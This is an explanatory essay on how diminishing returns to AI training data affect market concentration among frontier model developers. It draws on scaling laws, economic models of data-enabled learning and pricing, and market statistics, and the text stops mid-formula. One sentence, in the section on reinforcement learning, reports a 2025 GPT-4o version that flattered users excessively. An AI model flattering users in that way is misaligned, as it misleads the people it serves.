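# Diminishing Returns to Data and Concentration in Frontier AI

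## Data, learning curves and concentration

Diminishing returns to data means that each added unit of data improves an AI model's performance less than the unit before it. A learning curve shows this by plotting a system's performance against the amount of data it has learned from. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Economists and policymakers care about the flattening because it affects concentration, the degree to which a few organisations hold a market's capability, users or revenue.

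Diminishing returns to data can either reduce or increase concentration. Suppose one developer has ten times as much data as another. On the flat part of the learning curve, the extra data improves its model only a little, so the smaller developer's model performs almost as well and a latecomer can catch up. But a developer that wants to beat everyone else is also on the flat part, where further improvement takes an enormous amount of data. If few developers can obtain that much, the best models stay with them. Which effect is larger depends on how fast returns fall, but also on how much a small improvement is worth and whether rivals can get the data at all.

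### Four kinds of data

The last condition varies a great deal, because "data" covers things with very different owners.

- **Public text** is the web pages, books and computer code that anyone can collect. It feeds pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers count it in tokens, small pieces of text that are often part of a word.
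- **Records of user behaviour** are what people type, click, accept and correct while they use a product. The company that runs the product gathers them as a by-product.
- **Expert-made tasks** are problems that programmers, doctors or lawyers write for a model to practise on, usually with a way of grading the answer. A set of such tasks with automatic or expert grading is a reinforcement-learning environment, in which the model improves by trying and being scored.
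- **Private records of the world** are hospital files, factory logs, bank transactions and the like. Organisations keep them for their own purposes, and nobody made them to train AI.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) gives examples of how AI developers obtain each kind of data. Common Crawl, an archive of the web, is free. Platforms acquire users' data through their terms of service, and some then sell it, as Reddit does by licensing its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year. Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with experts who write specialised training data, has annual recurring revenue of $450 million. Private records are mostly neither sold nor shared. By the paper's figures, general-purpose models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data, and most of the rest is in company databases and behind logins. However, this percentage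 measures volume, and a language model would probably learn nothing from a great deal of stored data.

Data is also nonrival, meaning that one developer can use it without leaving less for others, as when ten companies train on the same encyclopedia. So data confers an advantage only when its holder can keep others out. What matters for competition is therefore scarce data, meaning useful data that rivals cannot cheaply collect, buy or generate. Most hospital records are scarce in this sense, unlike most public text. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, use the hospital case to show how scarce data can divide a market. A healthcare provider that adapts OpenAI's model already has the treatment data it needs, while OpenAI would have to acquire that data before it could offer healthcare itself.

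Each kind of data also has its own learning curve. A model that has learned nearly all it can from public text may still improve quickly with more expert-written legal problems. Flattening therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of data.

### Returns, costs and three meanings of concentration

Diminishing returns to data are compatible with economies of scale. Diminishing returns mean that each additional unit of data improves a model less, while economies of scale mean that a producer's average cost falls as it makes more. AI models have strong economies of scale because training is a large one-off expense and answering one more question costs little. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Spread over a billion answers, $100 million is ten cents an answer, but over a hundred billion it is a tenth of a cent.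 A developer can therefore undercut smaller rivals on price even when its returns to additional data are falling steeply.

Third, a product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. In AI, the main possible source is a data feedback loop, in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that such effects existed but were minor compared with economies of scale. If diminishing returns mean that a model learns almost nothing from its billionth conversation, the loop has little effect.

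Concentration should be measured separately for capability, users and revenue, because these can diverge. According to figures in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), OpenAI's own products and the Microsoft products built on its models together took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and a user comparing the top two models would have preferred the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. Yet OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue, at least for the time being.

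Firms in a concentrated market do not necessarily have power over prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, describes the economist Carl Shapiro's warning about this. Efficient firms may have won customers from weaker ones, and a firm's measured share depends on how the analyst defines the market. For example, a market for "chatbots" would have quite different competitors from a market for "models that can do a day's programming unaided".

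### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law puts numbers on the curve. It is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and the computing power used. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models. The models had from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team fitted this equation to the results:

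L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because no person or machine can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

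The formula was immediately useful for deciding how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Gopher, a large model of the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.99. With the same computing budget, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times the data. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, which showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they trained them on.

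The data term B/D^β is the part that matters for concentration. The table shows this term at three scales, with model size held fixed, and the factor by which a developer would have to multiply its data to cut the loss by a further 0.02. A cut of 0.02 means that the model gives the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. The last two columns repeat the calculations with a later re-estimate of the constants.

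| Training tokens | Data term, published constants | Data needed for a further 0.02 | Data term, re-estimate | Data needed for a further 0.02, re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.179 | 1.5 times | 0.085 | 2.1 times |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 2.3 times | 0.037 | 8.7 times |
| 100 trillion | 0.049 | 6.4 times | 0.016 | out of reach |

Under the published constants, a developer with 10 trillion tokens leads a rival with 1 trillion by 0.085. If both datasets grow tenfold, the leader still has ten times as much data, but its lead drops to 0.045. The benefit of a tenfold data advantage therefore shrinks as datasets grow, which favours followers.

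The more data a developer has already used, the more it needs for the same improvement. At 1 trillion training tokens, reducing the loss by a further 0.02 takes about half a trillion more. At 100 trillion, the same reduction takes about 540 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many extra tokens. The developer also has to pay to process them, and for a model of a given size the computing bill rises in proportion to the token count, so this favours developers with more money.

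These results are consistent. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in data removes about 48% of the remaining data term, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. The formula doesn't measure how much money a reduction in loss is worth. If customers barely notice a difference of 0.02 in loss, the follower is in a comfortable position, but if that difference determines whether a model can finish a valuable job, the developer that pays for the lower loss may take the whole market for that job.

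The fitted numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours off a published chart, then refitted the same equation. They got E = 1.82, B = 2085 and β = 0.37, and their curve matched the points much better than the original. A lead author on the 2022 paper confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print added to the error, inflating the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size.

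With the re-estimated constants, more data can lower the loss of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens by only 0.016, so no amount of further text of the same kind could lower it by another 0.02. A rich developer would have to spend its money on something else, such as a larger model or a different kind of data. The advantage from a tenfold lead in data still shrinks as both datasets grow, and it shrinks faster than with the original constants.

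The paper's main recommendation, that developers should grow model size and data in equal proportion, still holds. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked it by reading the published charts more exactly. The central estimate agreed with it, but the margin of error was more than forty times as wide as the one first reported.

Extrapolation is a bigger worry. The original experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens, so every row of the table is outside their range, and the bottom row is at 200 times that amount. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla equation to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the difference in computing power between the two grew. The 100-trillion row is best read as an illustration of how a power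 law behaves, and developers' current pretraining losses are separate evidence.

### Who makes the leading models

As of December 2026, three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable public models. These are called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Between September 2024 and 1 September 2026, 13 models set a new record on this index. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind made two, and Anthropic made the most recent one.

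Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The strongest of them on Epoch AI's index in September was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, about five points below the record and slightly above the best models from Meta and xAI, though the margins of error overlap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), reported that Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek held most of the top places by popularity among open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

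Developers who release a model's weights rarely release its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its full data recipe. A follower can copy and adapt such a model without learning what data went into it.

How concentrated the market looks depends on the measure. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically kept that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because entry costs so much. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

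Revenue is concentrated in fewer companies. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" and put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Usage may be spreading faster than revenue. The same analysts noted that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. The comparison is loose because the figures are months apart and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT.

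## The case that diminishing returns weaken concentration

Several economists and legal scholars think diminishing returns to data mainly help followers catch up and weaken the data feedback loop. Manne and Auer (2024) argue in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that having the most data matters far less than having enough, and that many firms may be able to get enough.

People who hold this view still expect AI markets to have leaders, but they think leadership will depend on engineering, price and the pace of research, where rivals can compete.

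### Hagiu and Wright's model

The most careful treatment comes from two economists, Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that improve their products by learning from customers. The working-paper version, Hagiu and Wright (2020), has the following set-up. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price over an endless series of periods. The value of each firm's product to a customer is

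value = s + f(N)

Here s is stand-alone quality, the value of the product without any customer data. N is the number of periods in which the firm has already sold, which measures its data because each period of sales brings in one batch. The learning function f rises with N until it reaches a maximum, after which more data adds nothing. Customers are all alike, so in each period they all buy from whichever firm offers the better deal. A firm may sell below cost today to win customers whose data will improve its product later.

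The entrant wins the market, and keeps it, if its stand-alone quality exceeds the incumbent's by at least Δ:

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The subscripts I and E stand for incumbent and entrant. The weight that firms give to the next period relative to the current one is δ, a number between 0 and 1. Δ is the head start that the incumbent gets from data. It is the difference between how much the incumbent and the entrant would each learn if they won every period from now on, averaged over the future.

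A numerical example shows why the shape of the curve matters. Suppose learning can add at most 10 units of value, both firms have the same learning function, the incumbent has already learned everything, and δ is 0.9.

| | Curve that flattens quickly | Straight curve |
|---|---|---|
| Value learned in the first period | 8 | 1 |
| Periods needed to learn everything | 2 | 10 |
| Extra quality an entrant needs if it has no data | 1.2 | 4.1 |
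| Extra quality an entrant needs if it has one period of data | 0.2 | 3.5 |

The incumbent's data is worth 10 units in both columns, but if returns diminish quickly, an entrant with a slightly better product can take the market.

Smart thermostats have a curve like the one in the left-hand column. *Is knowledge power?* explains that a thermostat soon learns what temperatures a household likes at different times of day, after which further use teaches it little. Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest, the first maker of smart thermostats, later faced strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell even though Google bought it in 2014.

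Diminishing returns have to be measured in value to customers, which can behave very differently from technical accuracy. Hagiu and Wright's example is Mobileye, whose driver-assistance systems warn of collisions. Accuracy might reach 90% after a moderate amount of driving but need far more to reach 99.99%, so each additional mile improves accuracy less. But most of the economic value may come from the improvement beyond 90%, because it determines whether the system is safe enough to use. In such a market, a large stock of data could protect a leader very well.

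Δ depends on future learning as well as the data a firm already has. An entrant with a better algorithm gains more from each new customer, so it can afford bigger discounts, and Δ can even be negative. If both firms are already learning, an advance that lets them learn from less data shortens the time the incumbent is ahead. But if neither yet has enough data to learn anything useful, the advance strengthens the incumbent by letting it start to benefit from its data sooner.

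The advantage a firm gets from data also depends on whether its product learns across users or within one user. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's movements improve the traffic predictions for everyone. A thermostat learns mostly from its own user. The condition for winning is the same in both cases, except that for within-user learning N is the number of times that customer has bought from the firm. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, but it doesn't improve what the firm can offer new ones. Customers who foresee being tied in also insist on a lower price at the start, so the winning firm earns less than it would from learning across users.

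When a product improves while people are using it, each customer wants to choose the firm she expects others to choose, because their data will improve what she has bought. If everyone expects everyone else to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay even when they would be better off moving together. In effect, customers judge the entrant as if it were one period further behind. On the quickly flattening curve in the table, that extra period raises the quality advantage the entrant needs from 0.2 to 1.2, so expectations could account for most of the incumbent's protection. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from a similar effect, although switching to Microsoft's Bing costs nothing.

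Writers on both sides of the debate can therefore draw on this work. Hagiu and Wright wrote in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, an article for executives, that in most cases people "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper on early competition in AI, cites them for the opposite concern, that feedback loops can make an incumbent hard to displace even when a competitor has a better product. Both readings are fair. Whenever Δ is positive, an entrant whose product is better by less than Δ loses.

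In the model, forcing incumbents to share data also has a drawback, because an entrant that expects to receive the data later has less reason to discount now. Consumers can lose overall if the entrant's product is good enough that the entrant would otherwise have discounted heavily, but not good enough to win.

### Small leads that still win customers

A critic can accept all of this and still expect concentration. If the two firms in the table have equal stand-alone quality, the incumbent sells to every customer in every period on either curve. The flattening mainly affects the price it can charge. Against an entrant with one period of data, the incumbent can charge a premium of 2 units on the quickly flattening curve and 9 on the straight one. In this model, diminishing returns can therefore cut a leader's profits without reducing its market share.

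That outcome depends on customers being identical. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) instead assumes that a small lead wins only slightly more than half of head-to-head comparisons. In its model, developers divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and try to win as many comparisons as possible. The paper shows that diminishing returns can then bring developers' performance closer together, provided that those who are behind in a category can catch up quickly.

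Their data fits this reasonably well. On LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, and more of them came close to the top, though they kept distinct strengths. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, usage became more dispersed across developers. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably respond more to a new rival than the average ChatGPT user does.

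Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, likewise expect differences in taste to keep several firms in business. Some people prefer Claude's manner or its code even if ChatGPT solves more mathematics problems, and some will pay for both. This seems right for everyday use, but it is less convincing when a company has a difficult job that only one model can do.

### An entrant against unlimited data

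In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) prove that an entrant with finite data can outperform an incumbent with unlimited data, because the incumbent has to train for safety as well as performance.

Each company in the model trains a linear regression, a simple statistical predictor that stands in for a language model. Each input has a best-performing answer and a safest answer, which can differ, for instance when a user asks for dangerous information. The company decides what share of its training examples to label with each kind of answer. It wants the best possible performance but suffers reputational damage if its predictor strays too far from the safe answers. The crucial assumption is that the incumbent faces a stricter limit on how far it can stray than the entrant does.

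With unlimited data, the incumbent learns its chosen mixture perfectly, but that mixture differs from the best-performing answer, so a performance loss, G, remains. An entrant with no safety limit labels everything for performance, and its loss falls in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is now its number of training examples. The entrant catches the incumbent at a finite N, roughly G^(−1/ν).

Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate their results with a scaling exponent of ν = 0.34, taken from the Chinchilla study. At that value, if the incumbent halves the performance it gives up for safety, the entrant needs nearly eight times as much data as before. But 0.34 is Chinchilla's exponent for model size. With the study's published exponent for data, 0.28, the factor is about twelve.

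Diminishing returns for the entrant therefore make entry harder in this model, since a lower ν means a flatter curve and a higher data requirement. The limit on the incumbent's performance helps the entrant. When the incumbent has little data, this limit hardly matters, and the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent. As the incumbent's dataset grows, the entrant's requirement grows more slowly, at one stage roughly in proportion to the incumbent's data raised to the power 0.75, and eventually stops growing.

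Jagadeesan and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that incumbents face stricter limits. Some regulation puts heavier duties on companies that use a lot of computing power in training, and the public is more likely to discover failures in a model that answers more questions. The difference in regulation would not help an entrant that trains a frontier model, because it would need similar computing power and fall under the same rules. An entrant held to the incumbent's standard would get no advantage, and a successful entrant would attract more scrutiny as it grew. The extra competition also has a downside, because the entrant gets into the market by being less safe.

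### Fast following and reinforcement learning

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, accept that training the world's best language model is enormously expensive, but argue that matching it some months later is cheap. They call this fast following.

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons. First, better training methods keep lowering the cost of a given capability, which halves about every eight months by an Epoch AI estimate. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. Second, because capability follows a power law in computing power, the last improvements are the most expensive, so a follower that does without them saves most of the money. Their main example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. It clearly outperformed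 GPT-4, and DeepSeek put its training cost at just over $5 million, compared with over $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million excludes the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI also had research costs beyond training.

If they are right, a leader can charge monopoly prices only briefly, and only for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do. They put the followers' lag at about six months. Raschka's estimate of 93 days for the best open-weight model in December suggests that the lag has since shortened.

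Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even a company whose computing power grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. Their model assumes that the task is always to predict the next token in text of the same kind. A developer that finds a new kind of training task moves to a new scaling curve, where returns may still be high.

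Reinforcement learning is such a change, and Goldstein and Salib use it to argue against the data feedback loop. The model learns from graded problems, so progress depends on how many good problems and virtual environments engineers can build. They write that user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". They add that too much training on users' preferences can do harm, citing a 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively.

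They do allow that data from use could become valuable again if a model learning an electrician's work has to direct a person on site and watch the results by video. The argument also has a gap, because if environments replace user data as the important input and good ones are expensive, the advantage passes to whoever can pay for them. How much good environments cost and how quickly their benefits diminish are empirical questions.

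The main objection to the fast-following argument is that followers depend on leaders. A follower knows which methods work because someone else paid for the research, and it may also use distillation, training its model on the leader's outputs. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, lists distillation among the techniques that let firms compete without the largest datasets. He also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at 8.04% on some benchmarks in January 2024 and at 1.70% thirteen months later. He argues that the gap would have widened or at least held steady if data gave incumbents a decisive advantage.

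But if copying helped followers narrow the gap, a small gap does not show that they could advance on their own. The gap might widen again if leaders blocked distillation or withheld their best models. How much copying has helped followers is disputed.

Goldstein and Salib could concede much of this. They count roughly four firms at the frontier and think that may be close to ideal, because short-lived profits reward innovation until followers compete them away. Their argument is about prices and choice for customers, and it gives little reason to expect many firms to be able to build the most capable model at any given moment.

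### Firms rich in data that did not lead

Manne and Auer rely on the early history of generative AI. Google, Meta and Amazon had huge stores of user data when the technology took off, and Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of real chats. Yet OpenAI released the first really successful chatbot. They report that ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, while Google's Bard had 19.5 million. Google and Meta also had enormous photo collections, but the most popular image generators that August were Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion.

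Manne and Auer explain this partly by diminishing returns, but the big platforms may have had the wrong data. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email. He said that Google's email and calendar records were no threat because they contained no examples of an AI agent negotiating with a person. Early chatbots learned mostly from public text, which OpenAI could collect as well as Google could. So the case is good evidence that data from one market may not help in another, but much weaker evidence about how quickly returns to relevant data fall.

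In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), Abbott and Marar of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University turn the argument into a legal one. They argue that data is a cost of doing business, like machinery, because a new developer can collect it from public sources, license it, buy it from brokers or generate it, and data owners have good reason to sell to more than one customer. The article counts a cost as a barrier to entry only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than a proposed intervention would.

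By that definition, a market can be highly concentrated and have no barriers to entry. For example, the article reports that in December 2025 ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market and Microsoft's Copilot had 12.6%. Both ran on OpenAI's models, so nearly three quarters of the market depended on one developer's models.

Both pairs of authors also expect synthetic data to reduce the amount of real data that a newcomer needs. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) objects that an incumbent can use the same techniques and has better material to start from. Its larger dataset contains more rare cases, which a model tends to lose if it trains too heavily on synthetic data. The objection is sound, but an incumbent far along its learning curve may gain less from the extra data than a newcomer does, in which case the gap would still narrow.

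Google's later recovery is the most obvious objection to Manne and Auer's argument, though they had warned that the large platforms might catch up. Gemini, Bard's successor, had 14.6% of the chatbot market by December 2025, and Google is now one of the three developers at the frontier. It is hard to attribute this recovery to user data, because Google also had ample money and large computing facilities, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Meta had a comparable amount of user data, and its best models still trail those of the three leaders.

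## The case that diminishing returns strengthen concentration

A flattening learning curve can also concentrate a market. If each improvement takes more data and computing power than the one before, fewer firms can pay for it, and eventually only the richest can. The argument holds only if customers choose the best model even when its lead is small, and they might be content with a slightly worse one.

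Diminishing returns might well strengthen concentration. If two models cost the same, customers don't have much reason to choose the worse one, and a small difference in accuracy can greatly change what a model is useful for. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes about 61%. The extra half a percentage point may take a huge amount of data, but a customer with many such jobs would pay a lot for it.

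### How a small lead can take every customer

The economists He, Yang and Zhao (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, which models the market for AI together with the market for the data used to train it.

Workers in the model face problems whose difficulty ranges evenly from 0 to 1. A worker of skill z solves every problem up to difficulty z, so z is also the share of problems she solves. AI model i has capability z_i on the same scale and a subscription price r_i. A subscriber solves whatever either she or the AI can solve, which leaves her with

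max(z, z_i) − r_i

A worker more skilled than the AI gains nothing from it and doesn't subscribe. For a less skilled worker, the expression is z_i − r_i, which doesn't depend on her own skill. So all workers less skilled than both AI models buy the one with the larger z_i − r_i.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.62 and the follower's is 0.60. The follower can't charge less than c, its cost of serving one subscriber, and at that price a worker is left with 0.60 − c. The leader beats that offer at any price below c + 0.02 and gets every worker with a skill below 0.60. The few workers between 0.60 and 0.62 have no use for the follower's model, so the follower sells nothing. But the leader can charge at most 0.02 more than the follower, because at any higher price all of its customers with a skill below 0.60 would switch.

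The table compares this outcome with the one where the leader has no rival, assuming that workers' skills are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that serving them costs nothing.

| | No rival | Rival with capability 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | 0.31 | just under 0.02 |
| Share of workers who subscribe | 31% | 60% |
| Leader's revenue per worker in the economy | 0.096 | 0.012 |

The leader has all the subscribers in both columns, but competition from the rival cuts the leader's revenue by seven eighths. As in Hagiu and Wright's model, one firm can have every user and still earn little profit. If diminishing returns narrow the lead from 0.02 to 0.01, the leader's premium halves, but the rival still has no customers.

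The follower, however, can't recover what it spent on training. A company that foresaw this would not train the model, and without that competitor the leader's price would return to 0.31. Profits stay low only if someone keeps offering a close substitute without needing to earn money from it, as some open-weight developers may be willing to do.

### How far firms will race

Now suppose that two firms have equally capable models. They compete the price down to cost, so both lose everything they spent on training. If one of them improves its model by a small amount, it can charge every subscriber a premium of about that amount. He and colleagues show that this pays if

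G(z − c) > C′(z)

Here G(z − c) is the share of workers who subscribe and C′(z) is the cost of the next unit of capability.

Diminishing returns are captured by C′(z), the computing needed per unit of added capability. He and colleagues use a simplified scaling law in which reaching capability z takes (1 − z)^(−1/b) − 1 units of computing, where b measures the quality of the training data. If b is 1, C′(z) is about 6 at a capability of 0.6, 100 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. In an economy where solving every worker's problems would be worth 100 units of computing, racing ahead stops being worthwhile at a capability of about 0.89. Making the economy a hundred times as large raises that point only to about 0.99.

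Steeply diminishing returns therefore end the race, but the market still can't support two firms. Before the race ends, either firm gains by pulling ahead and taking all the customers. Afterwards, two equal firms would both sell at cost, and each would have done better to stay out. Concentration in this model comes from the large one-off cost of training and from customers who see the products as interchangeable. Diminishing returns mainly determine how capable the surviving firm's AI is.

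### Good data as a bottleneck

Diminishing returns have a more direct effect on the market for data. In the model, a developer trains on a single source, which can be ordinary data or better data at a higher price. Better data has a higher b, so the developer needs less computing to reach the same capability. In the table's example, ordinary data is free and has b = 0.5, while better data has b = 1. The last column shows the most the developer would pay for better data. This price is per unit of computing because the developer needs data in proportion to the computing it uses.

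| Target capability | Computing needed with ordinary data | Computing needed with better data | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 99 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9,999 | 99 | 100 |

At low targets, ordinary data is a reasonable substitute for better data, so owners of better data have to compete on price. Near the frontier, ordinary data becomes too inefficient to substitute, and the highest price worth paying for better data rises without limit. He et al. include only one buyer, but the table suggests that if several developers bid for exclusive rights, the one aiming at 0.99 could pay ten times as much as the one aiming at 0.90. The best data would then go to the developer that was already the most ambitious.

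This result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that better data changes the exponent, which makes its advantage grow as the target rises. If better data instead cut the computing bill to a third at every level, the highest worthwhile price would be 2 at every level, and good data would never become a bottleneck.

Even owners of good data may get a low price for it. A developer can train small models on a sample and measure how fast they improve, but the owner of an archive usually can't, so the buyer knows more about the data's quality than the seller. If the developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it needs to pay only the owner's cost of preparing and transferring the data, however good the data is.

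Owners who set their own prices do better, but they still lose out. Suppose a dataset is worth 2 if it is good and 1 if it is poor, both are equally likely, and each owner judges which it is correctly 80% of the time. If owners ask for what they expect their data to be worth, the optimistic ones ask for 1.8 and the pessimistic ones for 1.2. The developer looks for good data whose owner is pessimistic, because it costs 1.2 and is worth 2. If the developer wants one dataset, its average gain is 0.16 with one owner to buy from. With 20 owners, it has an 88% chance of finding such a bargain, and its average gain rises to 0.73.

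A newcomer that can't afford to run tests pays what the typical dataset at that price is worth, so on average it gets no such bargains. This adds to the advantage of firms with a lot of computing power. He and colleagues prove that, close enough to the frontier, good and poor data differ enough to make testing worthwhile whatever its fixed cost.

They worry that low prices will discourage people from producing good data, and recommend independently certifying its quality. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes another way the supply of good data could shrink: as models improve, ordinary creators rely on them more, developers pay less for the resulting content, and the most original creators may leave.

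### Tastes, capacity and autonomous AI

In this model, one firm takes every customer largely because customers agree on which AI is better. Each AI's capability is a single number, so no customer can prefer the follower's AI for its writing style or its skill at law. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) drops this assumption and studies firms that sell predictions to users, where one firm can be right about a user and another wrong. The firms tend to divide the users, each seeking a group that it alone serves accurately, and a change that increases one firm's share can also increase the other's. Today's chatbots have distinct strengths, so this second model seems to describe them better.

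He and colleagues relax a narrower assumption, that all less skilled workers gain equally from a more capable AI. If the more skilled among them gain more, a cheaper rival might be able to enter against a leader with only one model. The leader can prevent this by selling a weaker model at cost alongside its flagship, which keeps out any entrant whose model isn't better than the flagship. But the proof that the leader can also keep out an entrant with a better model requires the flagship to have cost more to train than the largest operating profit any firm could make in that market. The leader could not have recovered that cost either, so this part of the proof covers only a leader that has overspent.

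The model also assumes the leader can serve any number of customers at the same cost, although chips are limited in practice. If the leader in the earlier example could serve only 40% of workers instead of 60%, the rest would have to buy from the follower or go without. The follower could then charge more than its cost and spend the profit on its next AI model.

Finally, AI in this model is only a tool. Each worker buys at most one subscription, and the most skilled workers buy nothing. He et al. justify treating AI as a tool by arguing that current models lack the agency to work alone and that somebody has to be legally liable for mistakes. The first reason is out of date for software, where AI agents now complete long tasks by themselves. A company that can use thousands of agents may value a small lead far more than a single worker would. It would also use far more computing power, so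 the leader would be more likely to run out of capacity and leave customers for its rivals.

Market data so far does not show one firm taking everything. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures concentration among companies that charge for language model use by the token. Its index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly like going from two equal firms to five.

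Price trends are more mixed. The price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, but flagship prices showed no steady decline, because models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as models that don't. Part of that premium probably covers extra computing, but it still suggests that many customers buy cheap models for ordinary work and pay much more for the best ones when they need them. The top of the market could therefore stay concentrated while the rest becomes less so.

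### Feedback loops

A lead lasts only if winning customers today makes the next improvement easier. The data feedback loop is the usual explanation of how it could. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that the loop can keep competitors out, because they often can't copy or buy the data.

Diminishing returns appear to weaken this loop, since each new conversation improves the model less. *Structural Dissolution* (2026) argues instead that data in such a loop has increasing returns, because each added unit improves the model in all its future uses. This is partly right, because an improvement is worth more to a firm whose product has more uses, but each added unit of data still brings a smaller improvement.

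Suppose user data followed the Chinchilla curve, with its exponent of 0.28. If a firm doubles both its users and its data, the next unit of data improves each answer only 41% as much as before. But twice as many answers benefit, so the total value of that unit is 82% of what it was. Returns still diminish, but slowly enough that a large firm has nearly as much reason as a small one to collect more data.

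*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another loop, in which a more capable model brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This loop can operate within a single firm, and it works even if Goldstein and Salib are right that user data hardly matters for reinforcement learning, because the leader can spend the money on better training environments. The loop needs profits or willing investors. In the earlier example of a leader at 0.62 and a follower at 0.60, price competition from the follower cuts the leader's revenue by seven eighths, which could leave too little money to sustain the loop even while the leader has every customer.

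### When markets tip

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, ask when a data advantage becomes permanent. Two firms take turns to invest in quality, and customers move gradually towards the better product. Raising quality by x costs a firm

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

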